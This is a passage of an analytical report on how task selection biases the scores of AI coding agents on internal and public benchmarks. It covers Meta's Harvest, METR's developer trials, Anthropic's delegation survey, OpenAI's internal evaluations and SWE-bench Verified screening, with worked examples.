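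The reports that the filter kept were longer, averaging 1,239 characters compared with 772, and contained more terms that looked like names from the code, averaging 5.3 compared with 3.0. The phase 1 sample had already shown that such terms are much less common in Google's bugs than in SWE-bench. Preferring clear reports therefore makes an internal evaluation more like the public benchmark that Google considered unrepresentative of its own bugs.

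The agent's success rate within 20 attempts on the full set was hardly higher than the 25.6% in the 2025 paper, even though the agent now ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bugs are different, so comparing the two rates is a poor measure of progress between the models.

### Meta's conversations with an assistant

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated selection procedure of the same name, which starts from conversations between Meta's developers and an AI coding assistant rather than from tickets. The procedure produced Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a developer's request word for word, and fail-to-pass tests check the code it writes.

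| Rule | Stated reason | Work it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One assistant, and conversations with a single request | Scope of the case study | Debugging and design over several exchanges |
| Colleagues approved and merged the resulting change, which still contains AI-written code | Links the request to an accepted result | Requests where the assistant failed or the developer gave up |
| The change came from one conversation | The request is less likely to be underspecified | Larger jobs spread over several sessions |
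| The request does not cite the finished change | The agent could look up the answer | Some follow-up repairs |
| The request belongs to a testable category | Tests cannot grade the rest | Explanations, documentation, changes only to a user interface |
| The request is not an automated template | Not a genuine coding request | Routine merge-conflict and summary jobs |
| The change still reverts cleanly from today's code | Evaluators cannot recreate the old environment | Changes that later work has overlapped |
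| A test depends on the changed code | Unrelated tests can fail by coincidence | Changes without a relevant test |
| The test fails on a third run without the change | Early runs often fail because of infrastructure | Many deletions of unused code |

The rule about reverting exists because Meta's development tools work on the current version of the code. Some of the tools expire after 30 to 365 days, and some indices of the repository last only days or weeks. Evaluators therefore can't simply restore the code as it was when the developer made the request, so they undo the one change and leave everything else as it is today. This excludes changes whose code has since been rewritten, which probably favours code that changes less often. Nobody has reported whether tasks from that code are easier for agents.

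Harvest is broader than Google's set in other ways. Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and feature requests are the largest categories, and no category exceeds a quarter of the tasks. The selection procedure doesn't limit the size of a change. The median change is 39 lines, but one is 77,879 lines.

The requests also keep some of the team context that a tidier procedure would remove. Developers refer to internal systems by nickname, cite earlier changes by number, and ask the agent to copy a pattern from elsewhere in the code without explaining it. The agent can use internal search and knowledge tools to work out what they mean. Jha and colleagues also tested files where developers had recorded conventions and other knowledge about the codebase. These raised the success rate by 6.4 points for an agent with basic tools but did not help one with a fuller set. So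 a task that needs context is not always unsuitable or very hard, at least when the knowledge is written down and the agent can find it.

### Tasks that an AI has already helped to complete

Harvest requires a merged change with AI-written code, so a request can't become a task if the assistant misunderstood it and the developer wrote the code by hand. A request is also excluded if the developer needed a second message to correct the assistant. Selection into Harvest therefore depends partly on whether an earlier AI system succeeded.

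The effect on a later model's score depends on how much its successes overlap with the assistant's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant succeeded on half of all requests and the evaluators kept only that half. A newer model solves 80% of the kept requests and 30% of the rest, so it scores 80%, but its success rate on all requests is 55%. Some overlap is likely, since requests that are easy for one coding model are probably easier for others too.

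Selecting tasks very strictly for earlier success should produce high scores, but Harvest's are only moderate. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each, and average solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Perhaps the merged changes are weaker evidence of AI success than they seem. Jha and colleagues describe the rule without giving a minimum share of AI-written code, so a developer may have corrected or finished much of the work. The tests may also check details that the developer never put into the request. The scores still don't rule out a large upward bias, because nobody knows how often the same models would succeed on the requests that REAP dropped.

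This kind of selection could also favour particular models. If the assistant ran on one company's model, the surviving requests would be those that suited that model, and its successors might benefit. The results show no large advantage of this kind among the top models, since the best ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within about one percentage point of each other.

### How many candidates survive

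REAP kept 132 tasks from tens of thousands of candidate changes, which were already limited to conversations with a single request. If there were 20,000 candidates, it would have kept 0.7% of them. At that rate, Manski's bounds for the success rate on the whole pool run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, whatever the models score on the kept tasks.

Jha and colleagues don't report the losses at each stage in their text, but they did check some of the filters. They compared the classifier that picks out testable requests with human judgement on 100 examples, half of which it had accepted. It had wrongly accepted 3 of those 50 and wrongly rejected 10 of the other 50. They conclude that such errors shrink the benchmark slightly, but the size of the loss depends on how many requests the classifier rejects. If it rejected three requests for each one it accepted, it would lose about 39% of the testable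 requests at these error rates. Half of the wrong rejections were requests for a code change, such as adding logs, that the classifier misclassified as debugging investigations. Some of these are probably easy for an agent, so losing them may lower agents' scores on the benchmark.

They also compared two versions of the pipeline on the same pool. The first ran the tests once and then checked whether they were relevant to the change, while the second checked relevance first and skipped the initial run. The first produced 108 tasks and the second produced 132, including tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript that the first had missed. Only 95 tasks appeared in both sets, so more than a quarter of Harvest's 132 tasks are there because of the order of checks. The second version kept all of the first's fixes for types, builds and code style, but only about 60% of its jobs that delete unused code.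 These percentages only compare the two versions, so the losses from the raw pool are unknown, though they must be far larger.

Jha and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as "likely skewed toward cleaner, better-specified tasks" and warn that the scores apply only to the testable part of what developers ask for.

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026), an open-source benchmark, gives a fuller breakdown of losses. It started with more than 2,000 pairs of an issue and the merged change that resolved it, all with relevant tests, from over 100 Python and Java projects.

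| Stage | Remaining |
| --- | --- |
| Eligible pairs | 2,000+ |
| Bug fixes and features whose tests exercise the requested behaviour | 1,000+ |
| Evaluators could build a working environment | 400+ |
| Tests gave stable results | 200+ |
| Reference requirements and plan passed review | 163 |

About 8% of candidates survived selection, and the resulting tasks come from only 31 projects. The largest proportional loss, around 60%, came at the step of building a working environment, even though the code was public. The loss would probably be larger for code that depends on a company's private infrastructure.

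Despite these losses, SWE-RPG is hard for agents, which succeeded 31.5% of the time on average across 18 combinations of agent and model, including some released in 2026. The surviving tasks have on average 4.5 requirements that the original issue didn't state, and agents failed mainly because they missed such requirements. A procedure can therefore reject 92% of its candidates and still keep hard tasks if it doesn't select for clear descriptions.

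### What an outsider can check

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a report on a set of agent tasks from the Chinese technology company Tencent, objects to closed benchmarks that companies make from real use of their own products. Outsiders cannot inspect the mix of tasks in such a benchmark or "rule out selection bias toward the vendor's own agent". The report's example is CursorBench, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, but it offers no evidence that CursorBench is biased in this way.

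The objection also applies to Harvest, since Meta can't release its code. Meta's account is detailed enough for readers to see that task selection depended on earlier AI success, but they can't measure how much. For OpenAI's internal pull requests, readers can't even tell whether a similar rule applied.

Tencent released its tasks, tests and reference solutions, so anyone can inspect a task and run it again. The company built the tasks from public code changes, known security flaws and invented business scenarios, and matched the mix to its internal records of what users ask for. But the release doesn't include those records, so outsiders can't check the match. Tencent tests models with both its own agent software, CodeBuddy Code, and Anthropic's Claude Code. Results on the 80 coding tasks show no sign that the selection favoured Tencent's software, since all seven models scored higher with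 Claude Code.

Tencent's results by category suggest that some common exclusions could lower scores. Among the coding tasks, agents averaged 0.47 out of 1 on bug fixes and 0.88 on writing tests. Google's selection keeps only bugs, and Jha and colleagues list test generation among the work that REAP leaves out. If the same pattern held inside those companies, both rules would remove work that agents do comparatively well. The evidence is thin. Only 10 of the 80 tasks are bug fixes, and these are real faults from public projects with the cause withheld, whereas more than half of the coding tasks use code or data that Tencent wrote for the benchmark.

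## What staff put forward and what they hold back

Most of the filters at Google and Meta apply written rules to recorded data, such as the length of a fix, but an engineer who suggests test problems works largely from memory. She knows which tickets were harder than they look, and if she uses an AI agent every day, she has a fair idea of which ones it could solve. Nobody records the tickets she considered and passed over, so her suggestions form what Heckman calls a truncated sample. Evaluators can rerun a filter on the same candidates to find the share it keeps, but they can't calculate that share for her choices.

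Nomination can also bias a score more efficiently than a filter. A filter that limits the length of fixes, for example, raises the agent's score only to the extent that short fixes are easier for it, while a nominator can choose tickets because she expects the agent to solve them, or to fail.

### Why an engineer might suggest a ticket

| Motive | What the engineer tends to choose | Likely effect on the score |
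| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to explain | Tickets that need little team context | Raises it |
| Already finished | Problems with a known answer, rather than faults that the team never explained | Raises it |
| Likely to impress | Tasks that show off the agent, or tasks that show off the engineer | Raises it in the first case, lowers it in the second |
| Likely to defeat the model | Notorious faults, or tickets on which an agent has already failed | Lowers it |

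No AI company appears to have published how often each motive affects staff's choices, but the wording of the request probably matters a lot. Model 1 would solve 41.5% of the thousand invented tickets in the earlier example. Suppose staff can guess correctly 70% of the time whether it will solve a given ticket. If the company asks for tasks that show what the model can do, and staff put forward every ticket they expect it to solve, the model will score 62%, about the same as with the filter. If the company asks for tasks that would stump the model, and the same staff put forward every ticket they expect it to fail, it will score 23% on tickets drawn from the same thousand.

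Choosing tickets that one model fails also distorts comparisons with later models. Suppose the evaluators try every ticket on Model 1 and keep only its failures, so Model 1 scores zero. If the later models still solve everything that Model 1 could, Model 2 scores 38% and Model 3 scores 72%. The evaluation shows a gain of 38 points from Model 1 to Model 2, although the success rate on all work rises by only 22.5 points.

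OpenAI discloses that it deliberately chooses difficult cases for some of its safety tests. It built one set of conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. To test whether ChatGPT answers differently when a user has a typically male or female name, OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divided the result by ten to estimate the difference in normal use. That estimate is only as accurate as the factor of ten, which has to come from a comparison with ordinary use. A company that collected nominated tickets would similarly need to compare them with its ordinary work.

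### Tasks that developers withheld from METR

The best evidence that people let their expectations of AI affect what they submit comes from two METR trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source developers. METR published the first in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. According to Fortune, 16 developers completed 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

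The developers supplied the tasks themselves from work they still had to do, so they couldn't favour jobs they had already finished, as someone nominating old tickets can. The paper calls the tasks "unfiltered" and contrasts them with cherry-picked ones. METR did not pick them, but the developers could still choose which ones to submit. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI.

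Withholding tasks became a serious problem in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

Withholding such tasks biases the measured speed-up downwards, because AI saves the most time on them. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take four hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI halves the average time, from 7.2 hours to 3.6. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no speed-up. Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

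The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, and METR doesn't say what share of tasks those developers withheld. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the trial probably missed the most active AI users. Some developers also refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

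Some selection happened even after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were mostly the ones that would have taken longest by hand, their absence made working without AI look faster than it was. It also makes the comparison less reliable, since the finished tasks in the two groups may no longer be alike.

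The second trial's raw results suggest a modest speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the real effect and "only very weak evidence" of its size. The estimate for the returning developers went from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster in the second. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says this estimate was essentially unchanged, which seems to be a misreading, perhaps because METR writes the result as "a speedup of -18%".

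If evaluators turned the submitted issues into tasks for an agent, its score would probably be too low, since the missing issues include those that developers most expected AI to handle. With internal tickets, the suspicion is that scores are too high. But the developers withheld issues to avoid having to do them by hand, whereas an engineer who nominates a finished ticket has already done the work. The trial is therefore weak evidence of which way a company's evaluation is biased. It is better evidence that contributors act on their expectations of AI when they have a reason to, and that researchers may find this out only by asking them.

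METR is changing the design of its study, but most of the options it lists would shift the selection elsewhere. It could give developers fixed tasks so that they cannot withhold any, but then the researchers would choose the work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks, but it would put off even more of the developers who dislike working without AI and make an effect harder to detect. METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules.

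### What Anthropic's staff hand to Claude

An AI company's own engineers may be the people most likely to nominate its internal tickets. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and interviewed 53 of them, about which tasks they give to its model Claude. They said they tended to delegate work that was easy to verify, well defined or self-contained, and low in stakes. They mostly kept high-level design, and decisions that depend on organisational context or "taste".

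One engineer described a "cold start problem". Claude started without the engineer's knowledge of the team's codebase, and writing it all into a prompt could take longer than doing the job, so the engineer didn't give Claude the task. Evaluators face the same difficulty with tickets that rely on team context, and they also keep those tasks from the AI.

The delegated tasks therefore look a lot like the ones that survive evaluation filters. If engineers chose test problems by the same criteria, nomination and filtering would push the score in the same direction. But delegation is only indirect evidence about nomination, because the aims differ. People who delegate a task want it done and have to deal with the result if Claude gets it wrong, whereas those who nominate a ticket usually know the answer already, and a failed attempt has no consequences for them.

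The table lists the main reasons Anthropic's staff gave for delegating a task. The second column is a judgement about whether each reason would also lead someone to nominate the task.

| Reason for delegating | Would it also favour nomination? |
| --- | --- |
| The result is easy to verify | Yes, because the task is easier to grade |
| The task is well defined or self-contained | Yes, because it is easier to write up |
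| The task is simple but outside the person's expertise | Probably not, since people know more about problems in their own area |
| Code quality isn't critical | Probably not, since important problems are easier to remember |
| The task is repetitive or boring | Probably not, if the company asks for interesting problems |
| Writing a prompt is quicker than doing the task | Probably, since very small jobs make dull tests |

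Only the first two reasons clearly carry over, but they are the two closest to the suspicion about kept tasks. The reasons come from interviews, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people gave each one, so they can't support an estimate of the bias.

The comparison is more direct for an evaluation like Meta's Harvest, which starts from requests that developers made to an AI assistant and so can't include tasks they never delegated. If Meta's developers delegate the way Anthropic's staff describe, these requests are tidier than the full mix of work even before REAP applies its first rule.

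Anthropic's staff also give Claude work that it cannot finish alone. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, more than half said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, although they used Claude in 59% of it on average. The lowest available answer was 0–20%, so this group may include people who could fully delegate nothing. Respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate" differently, some as covering only work that needs no checking and others as including work that needs a light check.

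Delegation also changes what work exists. The staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without it, including small tools, extra documentation and exploratory projects. Some of METR's developers also said they now took on different kinds of tasks that suited AI's strengths. A company that draws its evaluation from recent tickets will therefore include some jobs that exist because AI made them easier, and agents probably do well on those. If these jobs appear in their real proportions, including them isn't selection bias, because they are part of the work mix. But the score could then rise from one year's tickets to the next without any change in the agent.

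Anthropic also points out that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown in its first trial, such as large codebases and a lot of unwritten knowledge, match the tasks its staff keep for themselves. Its staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and Anthropic suggests that skill in choosing what to delegate may partly explain this. Self-reported gains are unreliable, as METR's first trial found. But if Anthropic is right, its engineers can predict fairly well where Claude will succeed, and people with that ability could strongly bias an evaluation in either direction.

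The survey is also old for this field. The best models available at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and many of the staff said the boundary between what they delegate and what they keep was shifting. Their criteria for delegating may have changed less than the boundary, since a more capable model can take on harder work that is still easy to check.

### Problems that delayed OpenAI's projects

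OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the set of problems that had held up major projects, is the clearest public case of a company choosing tasks from its own work for their difficulty. Each problem took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches. OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the problems, but staff may well have suggested them, since people remember a fault that holds up a launch.

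The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 is the last to report both this set and the pull-request tasks in Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI also included the 41 research bugs that it later used to test GPT-6 Astra.

| Evaluation | What OpenAI selected | Tasks | Result in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monorepo-Bench | Pull-request style changes in a large internal repository | Not stated | GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of the comparison models; scores only in a chart |
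| Internal Research Debugging | Bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days | 41 | GPT-5.5: median of 50.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Problems that delayed a major project by at least a day | 20 | Best of three models: 5.8% |

The exact gap between the pull requests and the project-delaying problems is unknown, but it must have been large, because Monorepo-Bench was close to saturation by July, while the best model on OpenAI-Proof Q&A had solved about one problem in 20.

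Much of that gap could come from the format. In Monorepo-Bench the agent writes code to a description, whereas in OpenAI-Proof Q&A it has to explain what went wrong. The invented ticket about the stalled training run could supply a task for each. The timeout would make a pull-request task that many agents could do. If the stall had held up a major project, the two-day search for its cause could have become an OpenAI-Proof problem, and the same episode would then raise the score on one evaluation and lower it on the other.

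The 41 research bugs make a better comparison, since they also require the agent to diagnose real faults in OpenAI's own work. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% on them and at most 5.8% on the smaller set of project-delaying problems. The stated selection rules differ mainly in severity. A bug that took one researcher an afternoon could be included in the research set, but a project-delaying problem had to have occupied a team for more than a day.

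Some of the OpenAI-Proof problems were unsolvable under test conditions, but that probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 5.8% means solving 1.16 of the 20 problems on average. If half of them were unsolvable, GPT-5.5's success rate on the other ten would be at most 11.6%. About 18 would have to be unsolvable for the rate on the rest to reach 50%, and OpenAI says only that "some" were. Differences in grading, or in the tools and records the agent received, could explain part of the remaining gap, and both sets are small. The 44.7-point gap therefore isn't a clean measurement of the selection rule's effect, but it makes it plausible that severity alone could move a score by tens of points.

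The rule may also have unintentionally excluded problems that AI tools could solve. If OpenAI's staff were already using such tools when a problem arose, and the tools found the cause within an hour, the problem would not have delayed the project by a day and so could not have entered the set. This is the reverse of the rule at Meta, where a request could become a task only if the assistant had contributed to a merged change. OpenAI doesn't date the problems, so it's unclear how many arose after such tools became useful.

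It is also hard to measure progress with a set this difficult. In March, the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A was 8.33%, from GPT-5.2-Codex. In April, OpenAI compared three models, and the best score was 5.8%, from GPT-5.3-Codex, so GPT-5.5 did no better than an earlier model. The difference between the two scores is about half a problem. An improvement on ordinary debugging could easily have left the score unchanged, just as an improvement on cluster faults would hardly affect the score on a saturated set of pull requests.

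When a developer wants to rule out a dangerous capability, a score that is too low is a worse error than one that is too high. In March, OpenAI cited OpenAI-Proof Q&A, Monorepo-Bench and MLE-bench together when it ruled out High capability in self-improvement for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the project-delaying problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A biased scores downward, that would have weakened the conclusion, because a model could fail nearly all of them and still be capable of much of a research engineer's ordinary work.

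## Whether agents do worse on the work that filters remove

Dropping work biases a score only if the agent would have done better or worse on it than on the work that stays. The success rate on all work is an average of the rates on kept and dropped work, weighted by their shares. Subtracting that average from the rate on kept work gives:

bias = share dropped × (success rate on kept work − success rate on dropped work)

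The bias equals the share of tickets dropped times the gap between the model's solve rates on kept and dropped tickets. This is the covariance formula in another form. In the example of a thousand invented tickets, the evaluators drop 77.6%, and Model 1 would solve 62.9% of the kept tickets and 35.3% of the dropped ones. Multiplying the 27.6-point gap by 0.776 gives the bias of 21.4 points. If a company drops nearly everything, as Meta did for Harvest, the bias is almost as large as the gap.

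The success rates in that example were made up. To measure a real gap, researchers would have to run the same agent on both kinds of work and judge the results by the same standard. Most of the relevant studies change several things at once, so the evidence is much better for some properties, such as vague descriptions, than for others, such as cluster access.

### SWE-bench before and after screening

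In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench that became a standard measure of coding ability. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task on whether its description was too vague to be fair and whether its tests could reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the sampled tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified.

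With the best open-source agent software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of the 500 tasks in the screened one. If those 500 are typical of all the tasks that passed the screening, GPT-4o solved about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI removed. The screening therefore discarded some tasks that an agent could do, and OpenAI concedes that it was probably "overzealous".

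The score could have doubled because OpenAI removed broken tasks or because it removed hard ones. To find out which, OpenAI grouped tasks by the reviewers' estimates of how long each would take a developer and compared agents' success rates within each group. The rates rose within groups, most clearly in the two shortest, which have the most tasks. They would have stayed the same if the new benchmark simply had more short tasks, so OpenAI takes the rise as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks of all lengths.

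However, the screening removed a much larger share of long tasks. The figures in this table are calculated from the percentages and totals that OpenAI gives. OpenAI included as many tasks of over an hour as it could, so the 45 in the benchmark are presumably all that passed the screening.

| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks reviewed | Tasks that survived | Keep rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
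| Under an hour | about 1,322 | about 494 | 37% |
| Over an hour | about 377 | 45 | 12% |
| All | 1,699 | about 539 | 32% |

So a filter meant to remove defective tasks can also remove long tasks disproportionately, perhaps because bigger changes have more tests and more unstated details that reviewers can object to. Here, losing long tasks had little effect on the score. The effect would be largest if GPT-4o had solved none of the tasks that take over an hour. It would then have solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks, and raising their share from 77.8% to 91% would have increased its score from 16% to only 18.7%. A shift towards the very shortest tasks could explain a little more, but most of the 17-point rise must have another cause.

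Broken tasks are probably a large part of why agents do worse on the work that filters remove. OpenAI gives an example from the scikit-learn library in which the hidden test requires a warning with exact wording that the developers settled on only while discussing the pull request.

But a vague description isn't always a defect. As OpenAI later pointed out, people wrote these issues and pull requests to work together, often in long exchanges, so a developer on the project could have asked what was wanted. Part of the rise in GPT-4o's score may therefore come from dropping tasks that a short conversation would have clarified.

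The length categories are also rough. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that skilled contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four SWE-bench Verified tasks from the under-15-minute category. With that much variation within a category, the screening could have removed harder tasks without changing the category totals.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so many defects had survived a procedure that discarded two-thirds of the candidates. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the fix or details of the description for some tasks, so it must have seen those tasks in training.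 GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. High recent scores on the benchmark are therefore poor evidence that agents are good at well-specified work. Training exposure is less of a problem for the 2024 comparison, since both sets of tasks came from the same public projects.

### Requirements that an agent has to infer

PACE-Bench provides more recent evidence, from a company's own development records (Liu, Guan and colleagues, *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, 2026). Each of its 43 tasks gives an agent a product requirements document and an existing codebase. The median reference change is 1,465 lines across 15 files, compared with 39 lines for Harvest. An AI judge checks the agent's code against a total of 750 acceptance criteria that experts have audited. The best agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, delivered everything required in 6 of the 43 tasks (14.0%).

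That is far below the 42.9% to 58.2% that models scored on Harvest, but the difference can't be attributed to any one cause because PACE-Bench has larger tasks, different code and models, and a different kind of grader. It also counts a delivery as complete only if it scores at least 95 points out of 100 with no missing criterion, and the average task has about 17 criteria. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 17 only about 17% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score for partial fulfilment was 78.1. Even the changes that the company had accepted missed seven criteria entirely, so at least one of those changes would have failed.

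PACE-Bench also filtered its tasks, excluding very long conversations between developers and their AI assistant and requests too short to establish what the developer wanted. Experts then chose 43 tasks from the final 75 candidates. In 32 of the 43, the requirements document includes clarifications that the developer originally gave later in the conversation, so the agents being tested get them at the start. The removed tasks could be even harder than the ones kept, so a low score on PACE-Bench doesn't mean that the selection was unbiased.

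Comparisons within PACE-Bench are more useful because the agents and the grading stay the same. Liu and colleagues grouped the tasks by the share of criteria an agent had to infer from the document's intent. Across eight models, the average score was 75.0 when this share was under a quarter, 61.6 when it was between a quarter and a half, and 56.8 when it was over a half. All eight models did worse as the share rose. The score had almost no correlation with the size of the change or the length of the document.

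A filter for complete descriptions would probably remove many of the tasks in the last group. The 18-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks because Liu and colleagues tried twelve ways of describing the tasks, and the correlation's p-value rises from 0.006 to 0.076 after correcting for the number of comparisons. RealSWE selected tasks with complete information from two public benchmarks and found them no easier than the rest.

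Experiments that compare the same tasks with and without some details avoid most of these problems. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) reports that such experiments on SWE-bench Verified found that success depends both on how much information agents receive and on whether they can ask for clarification. An agent at work can often ask the person who filed the ticket, but most evaluations don't allow this. Vagueness may therefore hurt agents' performance more in evaluations than in practice.

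### Messy tasks

METR has tried to measure the effect of several such properties together. Kwa and colleagues work there, and their main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ converts any number into a probability. If t equals h, the number in brackets is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

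Longer tasks are usually harder for agents, so a fair test of any other property's effect has to account for length. Kwa and colleagues gave each task in two of their sets one point for each of 16 kinds of "messiness" it had. Examples include a resource the agent can use up, an environment that changes while it works, and mistakes it cannot undo. They then compared the success rate on each task with the rate the curve predicts from its length.

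Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If an evaluation kept tasks with two messiness points and dropped equally long ones with six, agents' success rate would by that estimate be about 32 percentage points lower on the dropped tasks, a larger gap than in the example of invented tickets. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain.

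The 8-point estimate is probably too high. Kwa and colleagues chose properties that they expected to make tasks harder for the models of the time, and they warn that this would exaggerate the relationship. The estimate may also fit models from other periods less well. The newest model in their data is from early 2025, so the estimate could be wrong for current agents even if it was right for the models they studied.

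Their adjustment for length has a problem too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose again beyond 30 minutes. A curve that assumes a steady rise will therefore give the wrong expected difficulty for some tasks. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so part of this error could show up as an effect of messiness, though the direction isn't obvious.

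The estimate also can't be extended to very messy work. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than eight, whereas Kwa and colleagues would give "write a good research paper" between nine and 15. If the trend were linear, going from 3.2 points to ten would lower the success rate by 55 percentage points, which would put many models below zero.

Between January 2023 and May 2025, agents' success rate on tasks that take a person less than an hour rose by 40 points on both the messier and the tidier half of those tasks. Over that period, a filter that removed messy work would have overstated what agents could do but shown about the right rate of improvement. In the earlier invented example, the filter began to hide progress only once agents had nearly run out of tidy tasks to improve on, and the models METR tested had not reached that point.

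Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR should have led with the messier half of its tasks, on which no model exceeded a 30% success rate. That limit can't apply to the messier tasks of under an hour in METR's later data, because success rates on those tasks rose by 40 points and so must have reached at least 40%. The 30% limit may describe messy tasks of all lengths, or results from before METR added newer models.

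Transformer's raw comparison, which doesn't control for task length, is the right kind for measuring selection bias, though it is a poor guide to why agents fail. If a filter removes messy tasks and those tasks are also longer, the agent's extra failures on them count towards the gap whether messiness or length causes them. The figure of 8 points per unit of messiness excludes the effect of length, so it could understate the effect of such a filter.

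### Tickets that rely on team context

Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on real internal work. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories, whether or not a test could check the result, and split one into two. The repository's maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's pull request, with 1 for code they could merge as it was and 0 for code that needed a fundamental rewrite. The table shows how long the maintainers and outside contractors took, along with the average score of OpenAI's o1 model.

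| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| 9, first part | 235 minutes | No figure | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | No figure | 0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0 |

On METR's standard tasks, o1 had a 50% time horizon of about 39 minutes. Five of the six issues took a maintainer 20 minutes or less. If maintainers' times were a good guide to difficulty, o1 should have succeeded at well over half of those five, but its average score on them was 0.35. The contractors' times, which were 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers', predicted the models' results reasonably well.

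Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten files. A maintainer who already knew the code needed less than five minutes, but three AI models failed in about 30 attempts. Jobs like this look small in a company's records because the people who do them have already spent months learning the code. METR concludes that time horizons correspond better to the work of someone with little context. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a new hire or a remote contractor as examples.

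Agents will therefore probably do worse on a company's tickets that need context than on self-contained tickets that took its own engineers the same recorded time. But six tasks from one repository can't establish the size of the gap, and all three models in the test date from 2024.

The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools or techniques that the code used, whereas the models knew these but had trouble with the wider codebase. Written background might help an agent with the codebase. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 28 PACE-Bench tasks for which such material existed, running Qwen3.7-Max with no extra material and with three kinds of internal knowledge.

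| What the agent received | Average score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra material | 58.5 | |
| File paths and names of relevant code | 57.8 | −0.7 |
| Knowledge matched to the task and repository | 59.2 | +0.7 |
| Long shared documentation | 57.0 | −1.5 |

None of the three made much difference. At Meta, too, files of recorded knowledge helped only an agent with basic tools. One explanation for both results is that a lack of written knowledge isn't the main obstacle for agents that can explore the code themselves. Another is that the documents omit the information agents need. In the ticket about the stalled training run, for example, the engineer learned of the driver update from a colleague over lunch, and a guide to the codebase wouldn't include it.

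Agents probably fail more often on tickets whose context nobody wrote down, but neither experiment tested such tickets. Google's agent did worse on bugs reported by people than on those reported by automated tools, but the bugs themselves also differed.

### Large changes and widely shared code

Google's rules excluded large fixes and, in the later set, changes to widely shared code. Shayanfar and colleagues provide evidence on whether such changes are harder. They ran six combinations of model and agent software (three with Claude models and three with Qwen models) on 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks. For each task, they measured how widely the reference solution was spread across the codebase and how central the affected code was. Measures of centrality included how many other modules depend on the code and how often developers had recently changed it.

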